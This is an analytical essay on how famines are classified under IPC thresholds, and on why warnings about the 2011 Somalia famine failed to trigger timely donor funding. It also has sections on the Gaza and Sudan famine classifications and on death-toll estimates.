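Much of a famine declaration's value comes from its rarity. Aid agencies describe many crises in alarming terms, and donors can't easily tell which is worst. In 2011, some donors wanted figures on deaths before they would act. Few places ever meet the thresholds for famine, so the word carries a weight that ordinary appeals lack. If analysts had called every severe drought a famine, the July 2011 declaration would probably have raised much less money.

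Fixed thresholds also make it possible to compare crises. Checchi and Robinson could compare deaths in 2010–12 with those in Somalia's 1992–93 famine, but they note that the definitions of famine differed. Numbers also give analysts some protection from people who want a particular answer, such as a government that may want to deny a famine on its territory or a charity raising money that may want to announce one. Both find it harder to argue with a survey that outsiders have checked. By 2 September 2011, FSNAU had results from eight of its August surveys, and CDC had verified six of them.

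But a strict threshold can put places that hardly differ into different categories. In August 2011, the death rate among agropastoralists was 2.17 in Bay, with a margin of error from 1.64 to 2.88, and 1.84 in Juba, with a margin from 1.36 to 2.49. These ranges overlap so much that nobody could say with confidence which group was dying faster. Both groups were past the malnutrition threshold, but Bay was classified as a famine while Juba remained an emergency because only Bay's estimated death rate was above 2. Day's account of Ayod County in South Sudan shows the same problem, as the measured rate there slipped from just above 2 to just below it.

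A death rate also measures how intense a crisis is, not how many people it affects. An emergency with a death rate of 1.5 per 10,000 people per day kills 150 people a day in a population of a million, more than a famine exactly at the threshold kills in a population of 500,000. In early September 2011, 3.3 million Somalis were in Phase 4 or 5, but only 750,000 of them were in Famine, so looking only at the declared areas would have missed more than three-quarters of the people who needed help to stay alive.

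The IPC's thresholds define famine well, but the most serious objection is that a classification comes too late to be a good signal for starting aid. The surveys, recall periods and outside checks that make it credible also delay it. The delay does little harm if governments use the classification to establish what happened, but great harm if they wait for it before paying for aid, because the cheapest and most useful forms of help have to arrive months earlier.

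### What analysts have added

Since 2011 the IPC partnership has kept the three thresholds and added procedures for applying them. The Famine Review Committee, a small panel of independent experts on food, nutrition and mortality, now examines the evidence when a country's analysts find or project Famine, or can't agree. It checks whether the analysts' data support their conclusion, which CDC and others did less formally in 2011, but doesn't carry out its own surveys.

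The committee can also endorse a projection, which lets analysts use the word "Famine" before the deaths have occurred. In September 2011, FEWS NET and FSNAU expected Famine to spread by December to the farming areas of Gedo, Juba and Hiran and more of Middle Shabelle. It did not, and October surveys of local people in Juba found death rates between 0.94 and 1.55. FEWS NET and FSNAU had stated their assumption that aid would stay at its current level, but aid increased and the autumn rains were above average. A "risk of Famine" warning, such as the IPC's for Baidoa in 2026, is harder to prove wrong than a projection of Famine.

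The biggest change allows analysts to classify Famine on partial evidence. They need clear evidence that an area has passed two of the three thresholds, and enough other information to reasonably infer that it has passed the third. The IPC calls this Famine with "reasonable evidence". Analysts may also use the circumference of children's upper arms, which is much quicker to measure than height and weight. Because the two methods give different results, the malnutrition threshold for arm measurements is 15 per cent instead of 30.

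Under this rule, analysts might have been able to classify parts of southern Somalia as in famine in May or June 2011, when food access and malnutrition had already crossed their thresholds. But they could also have misclassified Bay that July. If they had inferred its death rate from its malnutrition rate, they would probably have put it above 2 per 10,000 people per day, and the survey found 1.10. The classification would have been wrong for only a few weeks and would have done much more good than harm, but critics could still have cited the error.

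Statistical models can also estimate death rates where survey data are missing. Checchi and Robinson built one that predicts death rates from food prices and wages two months or so earlier, as well as conflict, epidemics, the presence of food aid, and where and how people live. They needed it because surveys directly covered only about 40 per cent of the 258,000 deaths in their estimate. The model should come within 0.5 deaths per 10,000 people per day of the true rate about 77 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough for estimating a total over many months, but an error of 0.5 is a quarter of the Famine threshold, so the model can't establish whether a particular district has crossed it.

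These methods all work worst in wars. Day reports that a survey in Ayod in June 2017 put 29 per cent of households in Phase 5, above the required 20 per cent, but it covered only 80 households, 23 of them in Phase 5. By the time a later survey measured deaths, food aid had recently reached more than half of the clusters sampled.

### Gaza

Analysts disagreed about Gaza well before they classified a famine there. In March 2024 the Famine Review Committee projected that Famine was imminent in northern Gaza. More food then got in, and in June the committee concluded that the available evidence didn't show that Famine was occurring. It also declined to endorse a FEWS NET analysis which found that Famine had been possible or even likely since April. In December 2024 FEWS NET issued another warning about the far north. The US ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, publicly attacked it for overestimating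 how many people remained there, and FEWS NET withdrew it at the request of USAID, its funder. It was fair to question the population figure, but the episode also showed how easily a funder could get a warning withdrawn.

In August 2025 the committee confirmed Famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, and projected that Famine would spread to Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis within weeks. Between 28 and 34 per cent of households across the territory had reported very severe hunger in July, according to the Food Security Portal. The classification covered 514,000 people, nearly a quarter of the Palestinians in Gaza.

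Israel's government denied that there was a famine. It said that the IPC had relied on partial data, some of it from Hamas, and accused it of halving the malnutrition threshold to get the result it wanted. The accusation about the threshold is weak, because the threshold is 15 per cent for arm measurements and 30 per cent for weight and height. The complaint about partial data has more substance, because the committee had no survey showing that the death rate was above 2 and inferred this from other evidence. However, Israel controlled entry to the territory, and its war there was one of the main reasons nobody could do a proper survey.

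North Gaza was classified in a less severe phase than Gaza City, in large part because data were missing. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) records that analysts put 40 per cent of North Gaza's households in Phase 5, twice the share that Famine requires, and another 50 per cent in Phase 4. But they had too little evidence to classify malnutrition, so they put the governorate in Phase 4. Interviewers can ask about missed meals by telephone, but a child's arm has to be measured in person.

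The ceasefire of 10 October 2025 let in more food. In December the IPC found that no area was still in Famine, but warned that renewed fighting and a halt to supplies would put the whole territory at risk again, according to Gulf Times' *Gaza no longer in famine*. More than 100,000 people were still in catastrophic conditions. The December finding is consistent with the August one, because a classification describes a particular period and the food supply had changed. By mid-2026 all five governorates were in Phase 3, with 1.2 million people, or 59 per cent of the population, in Crisis or worse. IPC (2026) expected that share to reach 67 per cent by the end of the year. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Two-thirds of Gaza may face acute hunger by year-end despite improvements*, links the expected worsening to aid agencies running short of money.

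### Sudan

Sudan's army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, have been at war since April 2023. In August 2024 the Famine Review Committee found Famine in Zamzam, a huge camp for displaced people near the city of El Fasher in North Darfur. In December it also found Famine in two more camps near the city and in parts of the western Nuba Mountains. The army-led government denied that there was a famine. The day before the December findings were published, it suspended its participation in the IPC, calling the reports unreliable and an attack on Sudan's sovereignty. The IPC normally works through a national group that the government helps to run, so the suspension removed the usual channel for collecting and agreeing on data. The IPC continued without the government, and in November 2025 it classified Famine in El Fasher itself and in Kadugli, the besieged capital of South Kordofan.

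By May 2026 about 19.5 million people, two in every five Sudanese, were in Phase 3 or worse, according to WFP's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026). A drought caused by El Niño then spread across roughly half the country. In October the IPC issued an alert about a growing risk of famine in Darfur and Kordofan. The risk was due to war, displacement, lack of funding and the drought, according to allAfrica's *IPC Sudan Food Insecurity and Malnutrition Alert* (2026). In November UN agencies counted 13 areas of North Darfur and South Kordofan that could be in Famine by January 2027 in a reasonable worst case (Inquisitr's *UN food agencies warn hunger will worsen in 16 hotspots* (2026)).

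In two camps in South Darfur that surveyors were able to reach, child malnutrition was already above the Famine threshold in October. IRC's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* reports that child deaths had reached emergency levels, but the alert still warned only of a growing risk of famine. Bay was in a similar position in July 2011, a few weeks before its death rate passed 2 per 10,000 people per day.

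## The warnings, the funding and the deaths, August 2010 to April 2012

When the UN declared Famine on 20 July 2011, FEWS NET and FSNAU had been warning for eleven months, and people had probably been dying in abnormal numbers for more than nine months. The table below lists the warnings, the money donors gave and the excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the crisis. Most of the funding figures are Bailey's. The death figures are based on Checchi and Robinson's monthly estimates, which they published as charts, so the last column is approximate.

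| Month | Warnings and findings | Money for Somalia | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | La Niña likely to bring poor rains | | None |
| October–December 2010 | Deyr rains fail | | Start to rise |
| January–February 2011 | 2.4 million people need aid | $35 million from a UN pooled fund | Under 20,000 a month |
| March 2011 | Famine "possible" in the worst case | Appeal and funding flat | Under 20,000 |
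| April 2011 | Worst case "increasingly likely" | Flat | Under 20,000 |
| May 2011 | Gu rains "extremely poor" | Flat | About 30,000 |
| June 2011 | Second season has failed | 40% of the appeal met | About 30,000 |
| July 2011 | UN declares Famine on the 20th | $309 million by the 20th | About 30,000 |
| August 2011 | Famine in three more areas | $625 million by the 20th | About 30,000 |
| September 2011 | Famine in Bay | | Over 20,000 |
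| October 2011–April 2012 | UN declares Famine over in February | | Fall to normal by April |

### August 2010 to February 2011

In August 2010, after an excellent Gu harvest, FSNAU warned that poor rains later in the year could easily reverse the gains. FEWS NET predicted that herders in south and central Somalia, where it expected little aid, were likely to become "extremely food insecure" (quoted in Center for Global Development, *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy*, 2011).

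FEWS NET food security specialist Chris Hillbruner said his team had been "very confident" of poor rains from October to December but had seen only an increased likelihood of poor rains from March to May, according to Tatalovic, in *Forecasters 'warned of Horn of Africa drought' last year*. The March to May forecast mattered more, because a second failed season would turn hardship into mass death.

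On 2 November FEWS NET issued an alert, cited in Global Issues' *East Africa Food Crisis 2011*, advising that supporting people's livelihoods in advance could lessen the impact. The Deyr rains then failed. FSNAU's *Post Deyr 2010/11 Analysis Presentation* put the southern harvest of maize and sorghum at 18,000 tonnes. FEWS NET responded by warning that as many as five million people across the region would struggle to meet their basic food and water needs, according to the Food Security Portal's *FEWS NET Releases Food Security Alert for East Africa*.

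In January FSNAU raised its estimate of Somalis needing emergency aid by 20 per cent, to 2.4 million. The increase was much sharper in the south, where the number of rural and urban people in crisis had risen by 64 per cent in six months, to 855,000, according to Nur and colleagues.

The often-repeated count of 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings comes from the forecasters themselves. Hillbruner and Grainne Moloney, FSNAU's chief technical adviser, presented it at a meeting in Rome in January 2012, and Bailey took it from their presentation. That is about three bulletins a fortnight and one briefing a week. FEWS NET and FSNAU reported regularly, but the steady flow also made it harder to notice when the message changed. FSNAU's news page *In Focus* (2011) lists the alert of 15 March between a piece for International Women's Day and the monthly market update.

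### The alert of 15 March 2011

That alert was the first of the series to mention famine. FEWS NET's *Below-average March to May rains forecast in the Eastern Horn* (2011), a two-page document covering parts of Somalia, Kenya and Ethiopia, described two scenarios. In the most likely one, 60 to 80 per cent of the usual rain would fall, and more people would need aid between April and September. In the worst case, less than 50 per cent would fall, crops would fail and livestock would die in huge numbers. The alert mentioned famine only in the worst case, saying that "localized famine conditions" were "possible" in the poorer farming areas of Juba and Hiran, where aid agencies had little access and more than a quarter of children were already acutely malnourished.

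The famine warning applied to a few areas and depended on a worst-case scenario that FEWS NET did not expect. Even in that scenario, famine was only a possibility. FEWS NET gave no probability for the scenario, or for famine if the scenario occurred. An official who put the first at one in five and the second at one in two would have put the risk of famine at one in ten. Another official could have read the same words and reached one in four or one in fifty.

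The condition was met when less than half the average rain fell in much of Bakool, Gedo and Juba. But the analysts had named the wrong places. The UN never declared Famine in Juba or Hiran, and on Checchi and Robinson's figures these regions had about 27,000 excess deaths, roughly a tenth of the total, while Lower Shabelle and the Mogadishu area had 60 per cent. Some of the people who died there had fled from other regions, so the contrast partly reflects where people died rather than where they went hungry.

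The rest of the alert was much firmer than the sentence about famine, and none of it depended on the worst case. FEWS NET called for large-scale emergency aid to meet existing needs. It judged current programmes inadequate and expected no improvement before May or June, even if the rains were average. It also asked agencies to start planning immediately for a major crisis.

Hillbruner and Moloney, writing for FEWS NET, call the alert "a specific Famine warning". It specified the place and the amount of rain but gave little indication of how likely famine was. FSNAU's staff seem not to have treated it as a turning point. In Nur and colleagues' chronology of the warnings, the 15 March entry describes a crisis that was likely to worsen, and the word "famine" first appears in the 20 July entry.

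Forecasters may also soften their language because they fear being wrong. Simon Mason, a climate researcher, had found this in a study of other early warning systems, and Tatalovic put the point to Hillbruner, who denied that it had happened in the Horn. The March alert partly supports him, because its request for aid was blunt and its language was cautious only about famine.

On 21 March FEWS NET and FSNAU jointly warned that extreme food insecurity was likely in Somalia because of the drought and the lack of aid. The next day Mark Bowden, the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, used World Water Day to draw attention to what he called a severe drought. He put the number of people in need at 2.4 million, the same as in January, according to *UN official calls attention to severe drought in Somalia* (2011).

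### April to July

In April FEWS NET still thought Somalia would probably get about 80 per cent of its usual rain, the top of the range it had given for the region in March. But its *Somalia Food Security Outlook April to September 2011* (2011) also warned that totals as low as half the average were becoming "increasingly likely". FSNAU's April brief described worsening hunger in almost every sector, but its estimate had stayed at 2.4 million people for three months because it reclassified the country only after each rainy season.

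FEWS NET issued the next regional alert on 6 May. In the summary of its *East Africa Food Security Alert* (2011), it described the rains so far as "extremely poor" and advised agencies to activate their response plans. It said that conditions in Kenya, especially in the herding areas, were moving towards March's worst-case scenario. It reported that Somalia remained at Crisis and Emergency levels despite some rain in late April. Bailey's chart of warnings and funding for Somalia has a label reading "Worst-case scenario is being realized", which probably refers to this alert. Because the chart is about Somalia, the label makes the alert look more explicit about that country than its summary was.

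In June FEWS NET compared the drought with 60 years of rainfall records. The past year had been the driest or second driest since 1950–51 in 11 of 15 herding zones, according to USAID's *2010/2011 One of the Driest years in Eastern Africa in 60 Years*. The common description of the drought as the worst in 60 years probably comes from this comparison, but all 15 zones were in Kenya and Ethiopia, not Somalia.

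Bowden gave the starkest warning before the declaration. At the end of June he said that without immediate action Somalia was likely to see "a level of deaths" that would take it back almost 20 years (Inter Press Service, *U.N. Official Warns of Humanitarian Crisis in Somalia*, 2011). He was clearly referring to the famine of the early 1990s. When he spoke, the crisis was already killing about 30,000 people a month.

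Charities were no quicker to use the word "famine". In Aid Thoughts' *Famine prediction bleg* (2011), a blogger doubted that any charity had predicted famine early in the year and asked readers for examples. Readers found that Oxfam had issued a strong warning in January that did not mention famine. One linked to a December 2010 newspaper report in which the East African Community, a regional bloc, predicted famine for 2011. Jeremy Konyndyk, later a senior USAID official, replied that many charities had been pressing the US government in private. He thought they had avoided the word in public because critics accused them of using it loosely.

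### The funding record

The warnings had little visible effect on funding. Through the first half of 2011, funding for the consolidated appeal stayed almost flat, and below the level of recent years. Bailey points out that the amount agencies asked for also stayed flat, so donors were not refusing a growing request. The agencies had access to the same warnings but did not revise their appeal until the UN declared Famine. The unchanged estimate of 2.4 million people in need probably did not help.

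Some funding came early. In February the managers of a UN pooled fund for Somalia allocated $35 million to the drought response and kept another $12 million in reserve, according to the UN bulletin *Drought Brings Water Shortages, High Food Prices*. The grants were to cover food, water, health care, malnutrition treatment and livelihood support, close to what FEWS NET had been recommending since November, but they amounted to less than $15 per person for 2.4 million people.

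At the end of June the appeal was only 40 per cent funded, and Bowden said that some of the work most needed to save lives had received no money. By 20 July donors had given $309 million, or about $1.5 million a day since the start of the year. Over the next month they gave another $316 million, or about $10 million a day. The increase came after the UN declared Famine, based on surveys that had measured the deaths. No new fact about rain, prices or malnutrition could explain an increase of that size in a single month.

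The wider region had a similar shortfall. UN agencies had asked for $1.6 billion to help 11 million people in the Horn of Africa, and they had about half of it when famine was declared. Inter Press Service's *UN declares famine in two regions of Somalia* (2011) quotes Andrew Mitchell, Britain's development secretary, calling the response of rich countries "derisory and dangerously inadequate".

By early August 2011 the United States had given the region $459 million in that financial year and delivered 360,000 tonnes of food, much of which it had stored nearby in advance. The Center for Global Development takes this as evidence that USAID had listened to its own forecasters. But the US had severely limited its aid to Somalia since 2009 because of its sanctions rules, so Somalia, where hunger was worst, benefited least from the preparations.

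It also takes time to turn funding into treatment. Donors had doubled the funding in a month, but feeding programmes for moderately malnourished children in Somalia reached only 25,000 children in August, up from 18,000 a month early in the year, according to Nur and colleagues. About 260,000 children were moderately malnourished by then, so nine in ten were still not in the programmes.

### How many people died

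The UN issued no estimate of the death toll while the famine lasted. FEWS NET and FSNAU later commissioned Checchi and Robinson, of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and Johns Hopkins University, to produce one. They divided southern and central Somalia into 42 groups by region and way of life, and made the same calculation for each group in each month:

excess deaths = (actual death rate − baseline death rate) × population × days

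If a population of 400,000 has a death rate of 4.3 per 10,000 people per day, and the baseline rate is 0.7, excess deaths over a 30-day month are 3.6 × 40 × 30, or 4,320.

All three inputs were uncertain. Checchi and Robinson took the actual death rate from a household survey wherever one covered the group and month. Most months had no survey, so for those they used their statistical model, a regression fitted to 205 surveys carried out across Somalia since 2007. About 60 per cent of the estimated excess deaths came from the model.

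In the model, expensive food and an absence of aid together raise the death rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. For an agropastoral area in the south with frequent fighting, two epidemics, and a daily wage that buys less than 10,000 kilocalories of grain (about 3 kg), the published coefficients imply a death rate of about 2.1 per 10,000 people per day if the World Food Programme (WFP) was present, and about 3.1 if it wasn't. In a population of 500,000, the difference is about 50 deaths a day. This doesn't prove that WFP would have saved 50 people a day, because Checchi and Robinson used its presence as a stand-in for aid in general, and the areas it had left differed from the others in many ways.

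The baseline is even harder to estimate, because nobody can observe how many people would have died without the crisis. Somalia's death rate had been high for years, so the baseline depends on what counts as normal, and Checchi and Robinson tried three definitions.

| Baseline | Excess deaths | 95% range | Under five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 surveys from times when wages bought plenty of grain | 163,600 | 143,100–185,600 | 89,700 |
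| 12 surveys from places in IPC Phase 1 or 2 | 195,500 | 178,100–213,600 | 128,200 |
| The model's prediction if wages had kept their value and there had been no epidemics | 257,900 | 243,600–272,700 | 132,900 |

Checchi and Robinson preferred the third, which produced the figure of 258,000, because it gives each group its own baseline. It also produces the highest toll, partly because it assumes that no epidemics would have broken out in a normal year, which they admit is strictly wrong. It is more cautious about the war and the withdrawal of aid agencies, which it takes as given, so it leaves out deaths that these would have caused even if food had stayed cheap.

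The usual range of 244,000 to 273,000 makes the estimate look much more certain than it is. Across the three baselines the range is 143,000 to 273,000, and Checchi and Robinson think even their individual ranges are probably too narrow. The population is also uncertain, because Somalia had not held a census for decades. They assumed 9.3 million people in 2010, while the UN still used a 2005 figure of 7.5 million. Scaling the death toll to the UN figure would give about 207,000, which is probably too low because the population had grown since 2005.

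The figures for children are less reliable than those for all ages. The model for young children comes within 0.5 deaths per 10,000 per day of a survey's result only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the whole population. In Bay, the estimate of excess deaths is impossibly higher for children under five (20,900) than for people of all ages (20,700). This can happen because the two estimates come from separate models that aren't constrained to agree. It is reasonable to say that about half the dead were young children, but the figure of 133,000 child deaths is only an estimate.

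The totals are also inconsistent in one place. Checchi and Robinson estimate that 595,300 people died in the region from all causes, and that 290,700 of them would have died anyway. The difference is 304,600, about 47,000 more than their figure for excess deaths. They warn that their baseline totals are slightly imprecise, but this gap is large.

The headline figure excludes refugees who died in the camps in Kenya and Ethiopia, where the data were too poor for a single estimate. Checchi and Robinson thought there had probably been thousands of excess deaths in the camps. The figure also excludes deaths among people who fled elsewhere, and among those whose health failed later because of what they had been through.

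The study has faults, but it is the best evidence available, and its main finding doesn't depend on the choice of baseline. Almost every survey in Somalia before 2011 had found fewer than 2 deaths per 10,000 people per day, while some surveys in the south in mid-2011 found 5 or 6.

### How many died before the declaration

Excess deaths began in October 2010 on the preferred baseline and in December on the other two. Accounts of the peak differ slightly. The study's summary gives more than 20,000 excess deaths a month from May to October 2011, but in the main text the period ends in September. UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children*, which covered the study's release, puts the peak at about 30,000 a month from May to August.

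These figures set limits on how many people died before the declaration on 20 July. At 30,000 a month, about 79,000 people died from 1 May to 20 July, so at least 31 per cent of all the deaths came before the declaration. About 41,000 more people died from then to the end of August, and at least 20,000 in September. That makes at least 61,000 deaths after the declaration and at most 197,000, or 76 per cent, before it.

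The share of victims who died before the declaration depends on how many died from October to April. If excess deaths rose steadily from almost none to just under 20,000 a month, those seven months add about 70,000 deaths, and the share is 58 per cent. If deaths rose slowly at first and averaged 6,000 a month, those months add 42,000, and the share is 47 per cent. Roughly half is a fair estimate. Bailey, writing before the study, put the deaths before the declaration at tens of thousands, but they were probably well above 100,000.

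The estimates of early deaths are also the least certain. Few surveys covered the months before May, so most of the estimated rise over the winter was modelled from prices, fighting and epidemics. FSNAU normally surveyed after the rains, in the middle of the year and around the new year. Checchi and Robinson suggest moving the first round to between February and April, and adding extra surveys whenever conditions seem to be worsening. A survey in March 2011 might have given donors evidence of deaths four months earlier. It might also have found death rates well below the famine threshold, as the July survey did in Bay.

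By the same arithmetic, roughly 80,000 to 110,000 people died because of the crisis between 15 March, when an alert first mentioned famine, and 20 July. Officials acting on that alert could have prevented some of these deaths, but not all, since much aid takes weeks to arrive and al-Shabaab kept many agencies out.

It is also hard to say how many lives the late money saved. Deaths fell quickly in the last months of 2011, when aid was increasing. Epidemics subsided at about the same time, and a very good harvest in early 2012 brought food prices down. Checchi and Robinson think all three probably helped, but their data can't separate the effects.

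### What a sceptic could have said in March 2011

An official who wanted to wait in March 2011 had some respectable arguments, and several came from FSNAU. In FSNAU's January 2011 press release, *Somalia faces severe water crisis as drought looms*, Moloney noted that Somalia has poor rains about once every five years. She added that the two 2010 harvests together equalled an average year's crop, and that some households in Lower Shabelle and Bay still had grain from the first. Somalia had also exported a record 4.2 million animals in 2010.

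Most of this was less reassuring than it looked. The average crop combined a bumper harvest with a failed one, and by March many poor families had nothing left from the first. FEWS NET's March alert showed that sorghum in Bay cost more than twice as much as a year earlier, which would have been unlikely if grain had been plentiful. According to the press release itself, farmers and traders were hoarding. The record exports had left through the northern ports of Berbera and Bosasso, while cattle markets in the Juba regions had collapsed.

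Still, the remark about leftover grain was unlucky. An official who read the January press release together with the March alert would have worried about Juba and Hiran but felt somewhat reassured about Lower Shabelle and Bay, which together went on to have 45 per cent of all the excess deaths.

The sceptic could also have argued from recent history that Somalis would cope again. Somalia had been in crisis for so long that, as an aid worker told Bailey, "the map of Somalia is painted red every year". Food prices had soared there in 2008 and 2009, and the surveys had found no rise in the death rate. But in 2008 aid agencies were working almost everywhere in the country. By 2011 most had left the south, and families had spent much of what they had on surviving the previous crisis. FEWS NET and FSNAU had mentioned the lack of aid in their warnings since August.

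FEWS NET had forecast a severe crisis whether or not there was a famine, and had asked for large-scale aid on that basis, so uncertainty about famine was a poor reason for doing nothing. It was still the best argument available. FEWS NET's most likely scenario was a bad season without famine, and it had not said how likely a famine was, so an official could fairly have claimed in March that nobody had forecast one.

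The argument for waiting also weakened quickly. By 6 May, about half the rainy season had passed with very little rain, and the worst case was no longer remote. The appeal remained unchanged for almost eleven more weeks.

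## Why donors and aid agencies waited

FEWS NET reported on 6 May 2011 that the rains were failing, but it was late July before aid agencies raised their appeal and donors greatly increased their funding. To learn why, Bailey, a researcher at the London think tank Chatham House, interviewed 30 people from donors, aid agencies and early warning systems in 2012 and held a two-day workshop with experts. His longer 2013 report added field research in East and West Africa. The interviewees spoke anonymously, and each had some reason to blame someone else for the failure. Bailey himself had worked for Oxfam. But official evaluations of the British and Australian responses support much of what the interviewees told him.

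### Inside an aid agency

In most agencies, staff in the country concerned had to read the warning bulletins and alert headquarters, which decided whether to respond. Some agencies had never specified who at headquarters made that decision, or how. One interviewee complained that there were no "paper trails", so nobody could find out afterwards whether a decision had been made.

Country staff often passed warnings on by email. They could feel they had done their job once they sent the message, but the recipient, who might get more than 100 emails a day, could easily miss it. *A Dangerous Delay* (Hillier and Dempsey, 2012), a paper for Oxfam and Save the Children, also reports that people in the region were trying to raise the alarm in January and February 2011 but could not always get the attention of those who controlled the money.

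Country staff also had reasons not to press too hard for an emergency response. It meant redesigning programmes that their managers expected them to deliver. In one agency, staff were slow to raise the alarm because they thought a response would push them over budget. The agency had funding arrangements that would have prevented this, but the staff didn't know about them.

Many people hoped for rain. Agencies in Kenya gave this as one of their main reasons for not acting sooner. The hope was reasonable given FEWS NET's April forecast. But agencies in the Horn typically needed three to five months to start a new programme, so an agency that waited until May to see whether the rains had failed would start delivering aid between August and October. Research that Bailey cites found that agencies could cut this delay to weeks or even days by preparing in advance, and that most of this preparation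 needed no funding.

Contingency plans should have covered some of that work. Agencies usually wrote them once a year for generic events like "drought" or "flood", and one interviewee said the plans went unused. For Somalia, many agencies seem to have made no plan for a La Niña drought, despite the warnings of August 2010. The agencies never produced a joint plan, and they began planning seriously for a very large response only after the famine declaration.

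The UN's system for coordinating agencies did little to make up for this. It groups agencies into "clusters" by type of aid, and each cluster's lead agency is supposed to make sure someone meets the need. The World Food Programme led the food cluster for Somalia, although it had withdrawn from the south in January 2010. According to Bailey, the cluster did not meet in the last five months of 2010. It met twice in early 2011 and then not again until just before the famine declaration.

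Agencies also spent months arguing over whether to hand out food or cash. The World Food Programme's country offices received a margin on the value of the food they delivered, and the United States, the largest donor of food aid, preferred to give food. Bailey thinks these incentives plausibly explain why some agencies opposed cash, though he doesn't show that the incentives were the reason.

Oxfam and Save the Children were also slow. Both had begun small responses by December 2010, but Hillier and Dempsey report that Oxfam made the crisis an organisation-wide priority only at the end of June 2011, and Save the Children in early July. Some other agencies had done so in February. Both charities also say they struggled to find funding for southern Somalia, so an earlier decision at headquarters would not have been enough.

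### Why the appeal stayed low

The UN's timetable made the 2011 appeal out of date almost from the start. Agencies assessed needs in September 2010, before the October rains failed, and did not properly allow for the La Niña forecasts. In November they launched an appeal for about $530 million. To change it, they would have had to reopen negotiations with one another over whose projects to include, just after finishing the last round.

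The appeal figure also reflected what agencies thought they could deliver in a country where they had little access. Hillier and Dempsey point out that this could mislead donors about how much help people needed. A donor official who took the appeal at face value would have seen no sign that the situation was getting worse.

Agencies did not ask for more money because they saw no sign that donors would provide it. Donors had covered only 35 per cent of the existing appeal, and one interviewee told Bailey that a new one "would have looked ridiculous". Bailey found no explicit agreement to understate the need, but thinks a tacit one had the same effect.

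Donors usually suspect agencies of exaggerating and assume the real figures are lower, which gives agencies a reason to exaggerate. In Somalia, however, the agencies asked for too little until famine was declared. By August they had raised the appeal to more than $1 billion.

### Inside a donor ministry

A donor official had to choose between paying early and waiting, without knowing whether the crisis would come. According to Bailey, the consequences for the official were roughly as follows.

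| | The crisis comes | The crisis does not come |
|---|---|---|
| **The official pays early** | Fewer people die, but the official can't prove it and gets little credit | The money looks wasted, and critics can trace the decision to one person |
| **The official waits** | More people die, but many donors share the blame, and the minister can still be seen to act | Nobody asks questions, and the money is available for something else |

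Officials who released money early took a personal risk. One agency interviewee said of asking them for early money, "We are asking these guys to put their jobs on the line." Officials had to answer to taxpayers for how they spent public money, but had no comparable duty to Somali herders, who could not vote them out or complain to their managers.

Even if early aid worked, an official would have trouble showing it, because proving that aid prevented a famine requires knowing what would have happened without it. In Afghanistan, for example, estimates of the number of people affected by a food crisis rose from 3.5 million to 9 million between September and November 2001. The United States greatly increased food aid, and the head of USAID announced that famine had been averted. Bailey says it is still unclear whether famine was ever likely.

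Many donors shared the blame for waiting. No donor could have prevented the Somali famine alone, so no official could be solely responsible for failing to. Each donor could also hope that someone else would pay. An aid professional told Bailey that the officials who allocated money in different capitals had mostly never met and did not know one another's names.

A rough calculation with made-up numbers shows how much sharing blame matters. Suppose a wasted grant would do an official 10 points of career damage, and a late response to a famine would also do 10, but five donors would share the blame for the late response equally. If early action earns no credit, the official risks 10 points by paying and 2 by waiting, so waiting is safer unless the chance of a crisis is above 83 per cent (10 / 12). An official who bore all the blame for a famine would pay once the chance passed 50 per cent.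 FEWS NET's statement in March that famine was "possible" would have fallen well short of either threshold.

Bailey therefore sees delay as a way for officials to manage risks to themselves. They could ask for more information or pass the decision to someone else. They could also point to differences between warning systems, which he thinks served as an "escape hatch". Some systems had issued less urgent warnings about the Horn than FEWS NET and FSNAU, but according to several evaluations, the overall message was clear enough to act on much earlier.

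### Why officials asked about deaths

An early-warning specialist told Bailey that "all donors were interested in was total mortality". In February, FEWS NET warned that poor rains could lead to a severe crisis, but a donor interviewee said this warning was "not useful to unlock resources".

Officials had some reason for this preference. Ministers justify emergency aid by saying that it saves lives, and they can't tell from a rainfall total how many lives are at risk until someone has worked out its effect on harvests, prices and wages. Death rates also allow officials to compare countries competing for the same budget. Some donors' rules reinforced the preference. Bailey found that emergency funding could depend on a national government declaring a crisis, or on agencies showing that the money would save lives within a short period. A plan to buy goats from herders before prices crashed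 would have been hard to fund under such rules.

A high death rate comes too late to be a warning. Bailey therefore proposes that forecasters predict malnutrition and deaths, which would give donors warnings in the terms they use themselves and a baseline for judging whether early aid had worked. But forecasters have good reasons to avoid predicting deaths, and it isn't clear that better figures would have persuaded anyone in 2011.

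Donors already had figures on malnutrition. According to the UN data that Hillier and Dempsey cite, the median rate of acute malnutrition in the south was 16 per cent in August 2010, just above the usual emergency threshold of 15 per cent. By January 2011 the rate had reached 25 per cent, but funding for the appeal stayed flat.

### Habit, budgets and television

One explanation is that officials had grown used to bad figures from Somalia. Malnutrition in many areas was always above the emergency threshold, which is what the aid worker meant by saying the map was "painted red every year". The researcher Mark Bradbury had described this "normalisation" of crisis in 1998. When every year looks like an emergency, officials can't easily tell which one will become a famine. But habit is a weaker explanation for failing to react to a sharp rise, and malnutrition had risen by more than half in five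 months.

Many governments were also cutting spending after the financial crisis, and politicians were wary of using up an aid budget early in the year in case a worse disaster followed. Bailey cites a study which found that the American government was less likely to approve emergency aid when its budget deficit was large. Hillier and Dempsey add that the Arab Spring and the Japanese tsunami may have distracted donors. The tsunami struck on 11 March 2011, four days before FEWS NET first mentioned famine.

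Television coverage can quickly overcome this caution. One interviewee recalled that, after coverage of an emergency, a minister's office phoned with instructions to find "something to spend 10 million on by the afternoon". But television needs pictures, which a forecast doesn't provide. Before the 2010 food crisis in Niger, a charity struggled to persuade a reporter to go because there were no "dead cattle and cracked earth" to film.

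Bailey reports that many people credit Save the Children's media work in the Dadaab camps with moving donors in 2011. The studies he cites disagree about how much coverage matters in general. One found that a single *New York Times* article brings more American disaster aid than 1,500 deaths. Another, of American aid from 1964 to 1995, found that coverage had only a marginal effect on whether the government gave any aid, and that foreign policy mattered most. Research on crises of the 1990s and early 2000s also found that donors' security interests usually mattered more than media coverage.

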